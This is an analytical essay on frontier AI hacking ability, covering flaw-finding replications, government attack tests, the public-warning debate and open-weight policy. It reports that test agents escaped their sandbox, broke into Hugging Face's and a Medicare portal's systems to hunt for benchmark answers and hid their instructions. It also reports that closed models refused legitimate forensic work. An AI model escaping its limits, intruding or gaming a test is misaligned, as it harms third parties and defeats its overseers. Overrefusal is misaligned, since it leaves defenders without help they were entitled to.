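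A system can rule out many false alarms by running the program and checking whether the suspected flaw makes it crash. This works well for errors in how a program uses memory, which is one reason Carlini and colleagues concentrated on them. All 112 reports they sent Mozilla using this approach with Opus 4.6 turned out to be real. It works less well for logic errors, such as when a program accepts a forged certificate without crashing.

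AISLE later tried to answer the objection about preselected code. Its *System Over Model* reports that the company's automated pipeline found the FreeBSD flaw repeatedly without hand-picked excerpts, even with the 3.6-billion-parameter model. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the pipeline with two open-weight models on about 50 files, far fewer than a whole operating system contains. At first both models seemed to have missed the flaw. A second run found it, but among so many false positives that a person could easily have overlooked it.

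### A second replication, and what neither test covered

The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a second replication, by the company Vidoc Security. It ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with an open-source coding agent, which let the models work through the code in several steps. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none. In all three runs, both models found a flaw in how the cryptography library Botan checks certificates. In another library, wolfSSL, both pointed to the right part of the code but got the relevant cryptographic rule wrong. Scanning a file cost less than $30.

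Vidoc's results show that paying customers could find some of these flaws without Mythos Preview, though not that anyone can find them with free software, since GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 are large closed models. Carlini and colleagues had already written in April that Opus 4.6 found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked, and had urged defenders to start with public models at once.

Neither replication produced a working exploit. Fort told his models which protections FreeBSD lacked, then asked how an attacker might use the flaw. Most gave sensible plans. The attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions but had room for only about 304, so Mythos Preview had split the instructions across 15 network requests. None of the small models proposed this. Some suggested shorter attacks that might work, but Fort didn't test them.

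Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they had worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, and that this was a primary reason Anthropic restricted access to the model. Fort's results weaken the impression that only Mythos Preview could find such flaws, but they do little to weaken this reason for restricting it.

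This also limits the best-known dismissal of the announcement. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and Meta's former chief AI scientist, wrote "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion" on X, as reported in TelecomLive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*. He was replying to AISLE's post about its tests. He was largely right if he meant that older and smaller models could already do much of the analysis. But the tests couldn't support a claim that Mythos Preview was no more dangerous than those models, because they never measured whether any model could carry out an attack.

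In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, weighed the public evidence on both skills in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* It combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months.

Epoch was less sure about Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws. Serious published vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given many organisations free use of an expensive model, and they might have found many of the same flaws if they had spent as much on an older one. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool that its developers had already checked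 with several AI scanners. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools at finding problems. But Mozilla judged it as capable as elite human researchers.

### Tests by the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, could test the model directly. Its main test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed to finish a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment.

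The simulated company was an easy target because AISI had already given the model access to the network, no defenders were watching, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a later version of the same model, which finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, a gap at least as large as the one between the two versions would appear about a quarter of the time even if they were equally capable. But the later version also finished the industrial simulation, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts, so it was probably better.

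The two checkpoints explain some of the disagreement about Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, some early comparisons that found it no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used the older checkpoint, while Glasswing partners had the stronger one. GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, the same as the older checkpoint. A competitor had therefore matched the first published result within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, though not the second. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months.

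### The missing false-alarm rate

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that Anthropic had published neither a false-positive rate nor a comparison with existing automated security tools. She argued that refusing even a limited release for independent evaluation made it harder for experts to validate the claims and helped Anthropic look safety-minded. Another commentator, Henry Ajder, disagreed that this was "security theatre" and thought the claims seemed substantial.

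In April, Anthropic had reported that professional reviewers checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, called this impressive but incomplete. The figure measures how well the model distinguishes serious flaws from minor ones, and the reports had already gone through some filtering. Nobody outside Anthropic could tell how many false reports the model had produced.

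The dashboard now partly answers Khlaaf. By 2 November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by Claude models and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%). That rate doesn't cover everything the models flagged, because the firms had reviewed only about 17% of nearly 38,000 candidates, and Anthropic gives priority to those that look most serious. Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings to developers without outside review, and says that these may include false positives. The confirmed findings include some that other people had already reported and some that the developers are unlikely to fix.

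Khlaaf's request for a comparison with other tools has received less of an answer. Anthropic noted that an automated tool had run a faulty line in the video software FFmpeg five million times without detecting the problem, but that is only one example. A fair comparison would give fuzzers, older models and Mythos Preview the same programs and budget, then count the real flaws and false alarms from each. Epoch AI found no benchmark for detecting flaws in source code on which the best models still had much room to improve.

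Her complaint about independent evaluation was partly mistaken, since AISI tested the model and published its failures as well as its successes. But AISI tested attacks on simulated networks and did not count false alarms in real software. Glasswing partners also reported on their experience, but Anthropic had chosen them. An academic who doubted the company's claims had no obvious way to get access to the model.

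### One company deciding for everyone

Schneier's essay also objects that a private company was deciding which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first, while people who depended on the rest had no say. Better data wouldn't remove this objection. If Anthropic overlooked the software in a hospital, patients would suffer the consequences. The essay accepts that Anthropic seemed to be acting responsibly and that big software companies were a sensible place to start.

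The choice of partners may also matter for a technical reason. Models tend to do best on software that resembles their training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel. Medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems resemble it less. An attacker who understands such a system could supply the knowledge the model lacks, whereas Anthropic's engineers might not know enough to search it properly. The essay therefore recommends giving access to specialists in those fields and to academic researchers.

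Anthropic moved in this direction in June by adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some that provide power, water and health care. It said hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need such tools eventually. The company still lacked the safeguards it wanted before a general release, and to its knowledge every other developer did too. From the start it had suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects like Glasswing.

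These steps widened the group that benefits, but Anthropic still chose its members. It may also have had other reasons for keeping the group small. The Decoder cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough computing power to serve customers. The shortage of computing power and the danger could both be real, but outsiders can't tell how much each mattered. The essay calls for independent audits and a legal duty to disclose overall performance figures. Neither would require Anthropic to give anyone the model's weights.

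### What makes an announcement checkable

A laboratory can let others check most of its claims about a model's hacking ability without publishing an exploit for an unpatched flaw. The information it has to disclose depends on the claim.

| Claim | What the laboratory can publish | What it can keep private |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds real flaws | The share of a random sample that outside reviewers confirm, and results on repaired code | The unpatched flaws in the sample |
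| It finds more than other tools | Results for older models, public models and fuzzers with the same code and budget | The location of each flaw |
| It can write exploits | Success rates on patched flaws, with the usual protections switched on | Exploits for unpatched flaws |
| It can attack a network | An outside tester's results, including failures and the defences in place | The steps of the attack |
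| Unpublished findings exist | Hashes, with a deadline for revealing each document | The documents until that deadline |

A random sample would show what share of the model's findings are real, which is Khlaaf's main question. Suppose the laboratory gives an outside reviewer everything its model flagged, before any filtering, and the reviewer picks 200 findings at random. If 180 are real, the share among all the findings is probably between about 86% and 94%. Neither the laboratory nor the reviewer has to name any program publicly. The reviewer should choose the sample, because the laboratory could leave out embarrassing cases.

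To interpret each result, readers also need to know the exact model version, the number of attempts, their total cost, and any help the model had from people or other software. Readers who don't know the version could confuse the checkpoint that succeeded three times with the one that succeeded six times. If they don't know the number of attempts, they could mistake the $50 figure for a 27-year-old flaw for the full cost of finding one.

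Some claims, such as that the model works on software the laboratory never tried, can be checked only by running the model. The laboratory could let a few qualified outsiders, including critics it did not choose, run the model on its own computers and publish their results without its approval. They would report any new flaws to the affected developers before publishing.

Even overall figures can help attackers if they are too specific. If a table showed that the model breaks into one named brand of medical device nine times out of ten, criminals would know to look for weaknesses in that brand. The laboratory can give the detailed results to the manufacturer and the outside testers immediately, and publish them only grouped by type of software until the manufacturer has shipped a fix.

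## Public warnings about AI and the charge of hype

General warnings about AI, such as the warning that models may soon do AI research without human help, contain almost nothing an attacker could use. Critics usually accuse the people who issue them of advertising their own products, drawing attention away from people whom AI already harms, or being wrong, and rarely of helping criminals.

### The case for warning openly

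The people who decide to build a powerful model are mostly not the ones it would hurt. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer, and they can demand protection only if they know about the danger. Governments also depend on disclosure, because a ministry can't question a company about an incident it has never heard of and has little reason to pay for defences against an attack nobody has described.

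Employees usually learn of problems first, because they see a model's test results before release. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued in an open letter that, without effective government oversight, they were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. Six signed anonymously. The Hill reported that they complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. They asked the companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk.

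Even a vague warning can backfire. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) report in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that *Nature*'s editors argued in 2023 that doomsday talk fuels a race between countries to develop AI. A government told that AI will soon transform warfare might decide to build it faster. This is what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, and it is hard to avoid because a warning that alarms regulators may also make generals want the technology.

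### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They added that society might need more time, but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

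The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and several of its other founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement. By 2 August the list had grown to 1,324 names, according to Willison.

The signatories' views differed. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wanted to slow it down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quoted more doubtful signatories. Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a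 crisis.

The wording made this coalition possible because people could sign without agreeing on the danger or the timing. The blogger thezvi, who supports the statement, points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that it calls for preparation rather than a slowdown now, and that it doesn't spell out the full threat. The number of signatures is good evidence that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but we can infer little from it about how many expect a catastrophe.

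A list of signatures also doesn't show who refused to sign or whom the organisers never asked. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea, Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply, although senior people at both Meta and Google had signed.

The statement contains no data. Its only evidence of how close the companies are to automating research is that well-placed people think it could happen soon.

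### Are the warnings advertising?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google and founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, thinks warnings about dangerous AI serve the people who make them. She told Gil Duran in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (2026) that billionaires who invest in AI have warned of an apocalypse for as long as they have been involved. She thinks their coded message is that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and disaster if anyone else does. She linked the latest warnings to the defence contracts OpenAI and Anthropic want and to their expected stock market listings.

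An essay in Undark suggests that companies have another motive for such warnings, because drawing attention to a hypothetical danger requires them to give up much less than dealing with the harm their products do today. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, suspects something similar about the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, he blamed "incompetence and negligence" in the design of the test and said that the people responsible were diverting attention from their own culpability. Blaming rogue machines makes a company look better than admitting that it ran an experiment badly.

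Geoffrey Hinton is the usual counterexample to the charge of hype. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and he left Google in 2023 largely so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy companies typically played down the risks of their products. If frightening the public were good business, we would expect more industries to do it. Still, danger doesn't help sell cigarettes, whereas saying that a model can break into any computer can make it sound more worth buying.

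Gebru's explanation is also hard to test. She said that the companies had stepped up the rhetoric ahead of their listings and were now using it as an excuse not to list. If both listing and not listing fit the theory, neither is evidence for it. A better test would be whether a company keeps warning when doing so is against its commercial interest, for example when it means delaying a profitable release or supporting a rule that binds the company itself.

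A self-interested warning can still be true. A fire-alarm salesman has a reason to talk about fires, but his customers can look up how many houses burn down. Readers of *Pacing the Frontier* have no comparable statistics, so the signatories' motives matter more than they would if the companies published their evidence.

### Do warnings lead to rules that favour incumbents?

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, made the political version of this objection in 2023. He argued that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, and that fear of human extinction helped their lobbyists argue for rules that would damage it. Hinton answered that his own departure from Google didn't fit the theory of a big-tech conspiracy. That defends Hinton's sincerity, but Ng's worry applies even to sincere warnings, because lobbyists can use them just as easily.

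*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) lists the rules in question, including strict licensing, thresholds based on computing power and costly compliance procedures. These may favour established laboratories, depending on how governments design them. If a licence cost $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05% of its revenue on it, while a startup with revenue of $10 million would spend 50%. If the rule applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, the startup would pay nothing until it grew large enough to compete.

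Deliberately slowing only the most advanced AI developers would let their rivals catch up, while limiting everyone who approaches the frontier would keep today's leaders ahead. *Pacing the Frontier* leaves open which kind of limit to adopt, so its critics have reason to watch what comes next. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

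Leading AI companies haven't consistently lobbied for strict rules. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a Californian bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought it would burden the state's AI companies. OpenAI also signed the July 2026 industry letter in favour of open weights, which is hard to reconcile with an effort to keep competitors out. The objection that regulation protects incumbents is a good reason to read each proposed rule closely, but it doesn't justify a company keeping quiet about a danger.

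### Do distant dangers crowd out present harms?

Many critics accept that the warnings may be sincere but still think they do damage. They argue that time and money spent on a hypothetical superintelligence can't go to addressing biased algorithms, invasive surveillance or lost jobs. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) claims that people may come to accept such harms as necessary to avert a future apocalypse.

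Swoboda and colleagues broke the argument into steps and found gaps. Critics say that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy, and shifts the attention of companies and politicians to the future. Swoboda and colleagues reply that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that executives were already powerful. They also point out that Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in the same period that he vetoed the bill on catastrophic risks. This shows that politicians can deal with both subjects, but not how many more bills on present harms they would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

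In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk distract individual readers from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. They randomly assigned each participant to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

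If the critics were right, people who read about extinction should have rated immediate harms lower than people who read nothing. The table shows the difference between the two groups' ratings.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
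| Impact (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the seven differences is negative. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, enough for some effects to appear by chance, so they corrected for this. After the correction, only the increase of 0.18 in Study 1 was clearly significant, and it is the opposite of what the critics predicted. The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 narrowly missed significance, with an adjusted P value of 0.051 against the usual threshold of 0.05. It did not reappear in Study 3, which had more participants. The published P values imply that Study 3 is compatible with a fall of at most about 0.2 points on any of its ten-point scales.

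The headlines about existential harm raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3, on a five-point scale. But participants still considered immediate harms more likely.

The experiments measured opinions immediately after a few minutes of reading, while critics mostly worry about the effect of years of coverage. Participants could also give both kinds of risk a nine, whereas a minister with one bill to introduce or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point in its review of the evidence. It treats the result as a challenge to the idea that individual readers are distracted, but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

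Newer work suggests that existential risk attracts less public attention than more concrete AI risks. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Searches for "AI regulation" had stayed near zero until news of suicides linked to AI chatbots spread in August 2025. Several members of the team work for campaign groups that want to mobilise the public, and a message's appeal is only a rough guide to what people will do. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) similarly found that news coverage leans towards tangible harms such as misuse and misinformation.

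The two subjects may even help each other. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that focus groups on both sides of American politics responded well to a message that began with jobs and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face attack, and ended with future catastrophes. Focus groups run by a consultancy are weak evidence, but the result fits what Hoes and Gilardi found. The crowding-out objection is therefore doubtful as a claim about readers. Nobody seems to have properly tested whether it holds for research money and parliamentary time, although someone could compare how funders and legislatures divided their resources before and after 2023.

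### Is the alarm unfounded?

In 2023 LeCun called the fear that AI threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous" and said that people who expect machines to take over are projecting human nature onto them. He added that developers wouldn't build a system they found to be unsafe. Kaplan told Mounk that extinction by AI is a "made-up risk" that comes mainly from science fiction, and likened it to aliens landing tomorrow.

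Hinton said in late 2024 that he saw a 10% to 20% chance of AI leading to human extinction within three decades. Amodei has put the chance that things go really badly at 25%. Both figures are personal judgments, since there is no record of past cases from which to calculate them. Bengio stresses that experts disagree and that nobody yet knows how to guarantee the safety of a system more capable than its makers, and he considers this reason enough for caution.

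*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to *Nature*'s editorial, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a chance of one in 10,000 still amounts to 800,000. But this reasoning would also apply to Kaplan's aliens if someone assigned them a probability of one in 10,000, so it can't replace evidence that the danger is real. The comparison with aliens is still weak, because people are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to develop AI and nobody is making a similar effort to bring aliens here.

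LeCun's remark that developers wouldn't build an unsafe system is more important, because it can be compared with what developers say. Over a thousand employees of AI developers have now signed a statement that competition discourages any company from slowing down alone. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that people could rely on intervening later, since a system much more capable than humans might find ways to prevent it. Their argument assumes that such a system is possible, and LeCun doubts that current methods can produce one soon.

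Kaplan and the people he criticises agree on more than their dispute over "extinction" suggests. He thinks AI systems can be misused, be dangerous and "do a lot of damage", and he wants companies to test and control them properly. A warning that a model can break into computers doesn't depend on who is right about superintelligence. If he is right that negligence caused the Hugging Face attack, the case for telling the public about such incidents is stronger, because outside pressure can make a company more careful.

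The harms that OpenAI feared from GPT-2 didn't materialise, and people who remember that may take the next warning less seriously. Warnings would be easier to judge afterwards if they included a prediction and a date. *Pacing the Frontier* has neither, so a reader in 2030 could find it hard to decide whether its signatories were right.

### Three months of silence about a Medicare portal

A case in Australia shows what can happen when a company knows about a problem and says nothing. OpenAI had asked an internal version of one of its agents, without the usual safeguards, to research public spending on medicine. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), the agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme, and retrieved non-public files.

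OpenAI found the incident in a later review of what Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. The agency noticed the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived, and the public learned of it on 24 September.

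By Australian dates, 97 days passed between the breach and the announcement. For the first 54, as far as the documents show, OpenAI hadn't noticed what its agent had done. It then knew for 29 days without telling the agency. The last 14 days were the government's delay. Emails released in November show that officials worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready, so the government also wanted to control the timing.

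The damage seems to have been small. The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information. But the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. That weakness remained during the 29 days OpenAI knew about it, and anyone else who found it could have used it. A private email on 12 August would have let the agency start repairs without revealing the weakness to attackers. OpenAI may have needed time to confirm what had happened, but it could have sent a preliminary notice and corrected it later.

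Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach. It came to light only through OpenAI's records, which illustrates the claim that governments can't act on what they don't know. Once ministers knew, they set up a taskforce and ordered a review. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the minister responsible asked for the data to be moved from the outdated portal to a better-protected platform. The government also plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, and the breach has strengthened the case for it.

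The first public account also needed correcting. In September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the agent's contact with three other Australian websites, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's, appeared to have been "entirely normal". The documents released in November show that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the institute before it turned to Medicare. Outsiders could correct the account only because a senator had asked for the documents.

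### Showing a danger without teaching it

Companies and campaigners who want people to believe a warning often need to show them evidence. CivAI, an American nonprofit that builds demonstrations of what AI can do, presents some of them publicly but shows its biosecurity demonstrations only to private audiences, because some demonstrations are easier to misuse than others. Someone who watches a computer produce a fake video of a familiar face learns to distrust such videos, but little that a fraudster couldn't find elsewhere. A public demonstration of a model explaining how to grow a pathogen might teach viewers how to do it.

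In a private demonstration, the presenter can choose the audience and keep the model's answers from circulating. An official who watches can ask follow-up questions and then fund better screening of DNA orders without learning a usable recipe. The public can hear that the demonstration took place and what the official concluded.

The audience at a private demonstration may not be able to judge what it is shown. A legislator can see whether a fake video is convincing but can't tell whether fluent laboratory instructions would work. The models in the 2025 laboratory trial often gave novices wrong advice, which presumably sounded confident. A presenter can also show a rare success and leave out the failures. CivAI or any similar group could address both problems by letting an independent biologist choose the questions, check every answer and publish an overall verdict without the answers.

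## The claim that open models strengthen defence

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter that Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other organisations published on 24 July 2026, argues that publishing model weights makes people safer. This is a bolder claim than saying laboratories should issue warnings or report flaws, because the weights are usually the most useful thing a laboratory could give an attacker.

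Most of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models cheaply, increase competition and give customers more control over their data. Their case on safety takes up two paragraphs and has four premises:

1. Attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models with comparable capabilities.
2. When many people can examine a model, they find and fix more of its flaws.
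3. Closed models are not inherently safe, because they can also fail, and people can breach or misuse them.
4. Relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

The signatories concede that a developer loses control of a model's weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They conclude that governments should not prohibit open weights and should avoid "premature restrictions". Someone could accept this conclusion and still think a particular model is too dangerous to publish.

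### Kimi K3 and the talk of restrictions

On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that beat leading American models on some benchmarks. According to a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would look into whether Chinese companies were stealing American intellectual property and could impose sanctions if they were. A day later White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 with Anthropic's technology.

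The letter does not mention China, but its timing suggests that the signatories had these disputes in mind. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, Washington was debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Lichtenberg also noted the awkward coincidence that, a week before the letter, President Xi Jinping had claimed openness in AI as a Chinese virtue and urged countries not to stretch the idea of national security too far.

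### Who signed and what they stand to gain

The 25 original signatories included Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mozilla, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike. OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend, and Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Anthropic was the only leading AI laboratory that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

The best-known executives supported the letter with varying enthusiasm. Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity" and that the world needs both open and closed models at the frontier. Satya Nadella of Microsoft shared the letter on social media. Elon Musk gave it his "full support" before his company SpaceX had signed. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he was "glad to see this" and wanted America to win with both kinds of model. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta signed at launch,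 had argued in 2024 that open-source AI would be safer because more people could scrutinise it. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* suggested that how a company makes money helps predict its position. Nvidia sells chips, so it benefits from every additional model people want to run. Hugging Face hosts open models, and Mistral and Reflection develop them. Companies such as Replit and Perplexity build products on other people's models and would like to pay less for them.

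This explanation works less well for OpenAI and Google, which sell access to closed models just as Anthropic does. But signing required little of them, since the letter doesn't ask anyone to publish a particular model. Signing may also have earned them some goodwill among developers and in the White House, where David Sacks, an influential voice on AI, had championed open weights.

### Which defenders get the model

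The first premise is plausible for computer security. A team checking its own software for flaws would be at a disadvantage if criminals had a much better tool for finding them. The premise supports giving defenders access to capable models, but publishing the weights is only one way to do that. A developer could also give vetted users access to a closed model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

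| How the developer offers the model | Attackers | Approved defenders | Other defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, with the usual safeguards | Only if they get around the safeguards | Often refused | Often refused |
| Closed, with vetted access | Only through fraud or theft | Yes | Often refused |
| Open weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they have the hardware |

Open weights have two advantages over vetted access. They reach defenders whom the developer has never heard of or would reject, and people can use them without sending data to another company. The main drawback is that attackers get the model too. This matters little if attackers already have something equally good, and the benefit to defenders is then a strong reason to publish. Otherwise, publication creates a threat that defenders then need the model to counter.

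Shortly after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, argued that open source is the fastest way to give everyone the same capabilities, not just the biggest companies. "Attackers are already using agents, and they obviously don't respect any guardrails," he told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*.

### The attack on Hugging Face

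The attack began as an OpenAI test that used a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well the company's models could exploit software flaws. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI ran them with reduced refusals and without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure their maximum ability.

The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models got online through a previously unknown flaw they found in the software that supplied its program packages. They then guessed that Hugging Face might store the benchmark's solutions, and broke into its production systems to look for them.

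Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, made over four and a half days from 9 to 13 July. Most of them failed. According to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to the benchmark and a related one. It also read some technical records of search queries.

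Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, describes how a language model that sorts the company's security alerts helped to flag the intrusion. Staff then wanted AI agents to go through the full attack log, and first tried leading closed models through their commercial services. The requests had to include large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them. The company wrote that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

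The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to Hugging Face's later technical report (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai (Zhipu AI) had released in June. Business Insider had rated it about equal to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

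Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2 on its own computers. The model helped staff reconstruct the order of events, list the passwords and keys the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. It also helped them decipher most of the agent's encrypted instructions. The company estimated that AI did in hours what would usually take days. Neither the attack data nor the credentials it referred to left the company's systems.

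### What the attack shows

The case is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can hinder defenders, and that an open-weight model can do the work instead. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but companies with the opposite interest support parts of its account. OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with open models when the two companies made contact. Anthropic acknowledges on its help pages that its safeguards sometimes block legitimate security work.

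GLM 5.2's contribution to stopping the attack is less clear. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CNBC that the company had contained it "very quickly using this model". In its disclosure, however, the company credited GLM 5.2 only with the forensic analysis. If that is right, the main benefit was that staff understood the attack perhaps a few days sooner. In another attack, a few days' delay might give a thief time to use a stolen password.

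The attacker was also unusual. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, pointed out that whenever the agent sent the company's cloud systems a destructive command, it told them only to simulate the result. A criminal gang would have been less careful to avoid damage, so defenders might need a faster or stronger model against one than they needed here.

The case provides very little evidence about the harms of open weights. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it didn't know whether the attacker was using a hosted model with broken safeguards or an unrestricted open-weight one. It was neither, because the attack came from OpenAI's own models, whose safeguards the company had reduced for a test. So the attack doesn't show that criminals already have models this strong, which Delangue's argument requires, or that open weights would have helped them.

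GLM 5.2 was already available to everyone, including attackers, and it was good enough for the job. The case is therefore a strong argument against banning Chinese open-weight models, because a ban could have left Hugging Face with no suitable model. It is a weaker argument for publishing the weights of a more capable model, such as Mythos Preview. Reading the record of an attack may require less skill than devising the attack. If so, defenders can do much of this reading with models that add little to what attackers already have.

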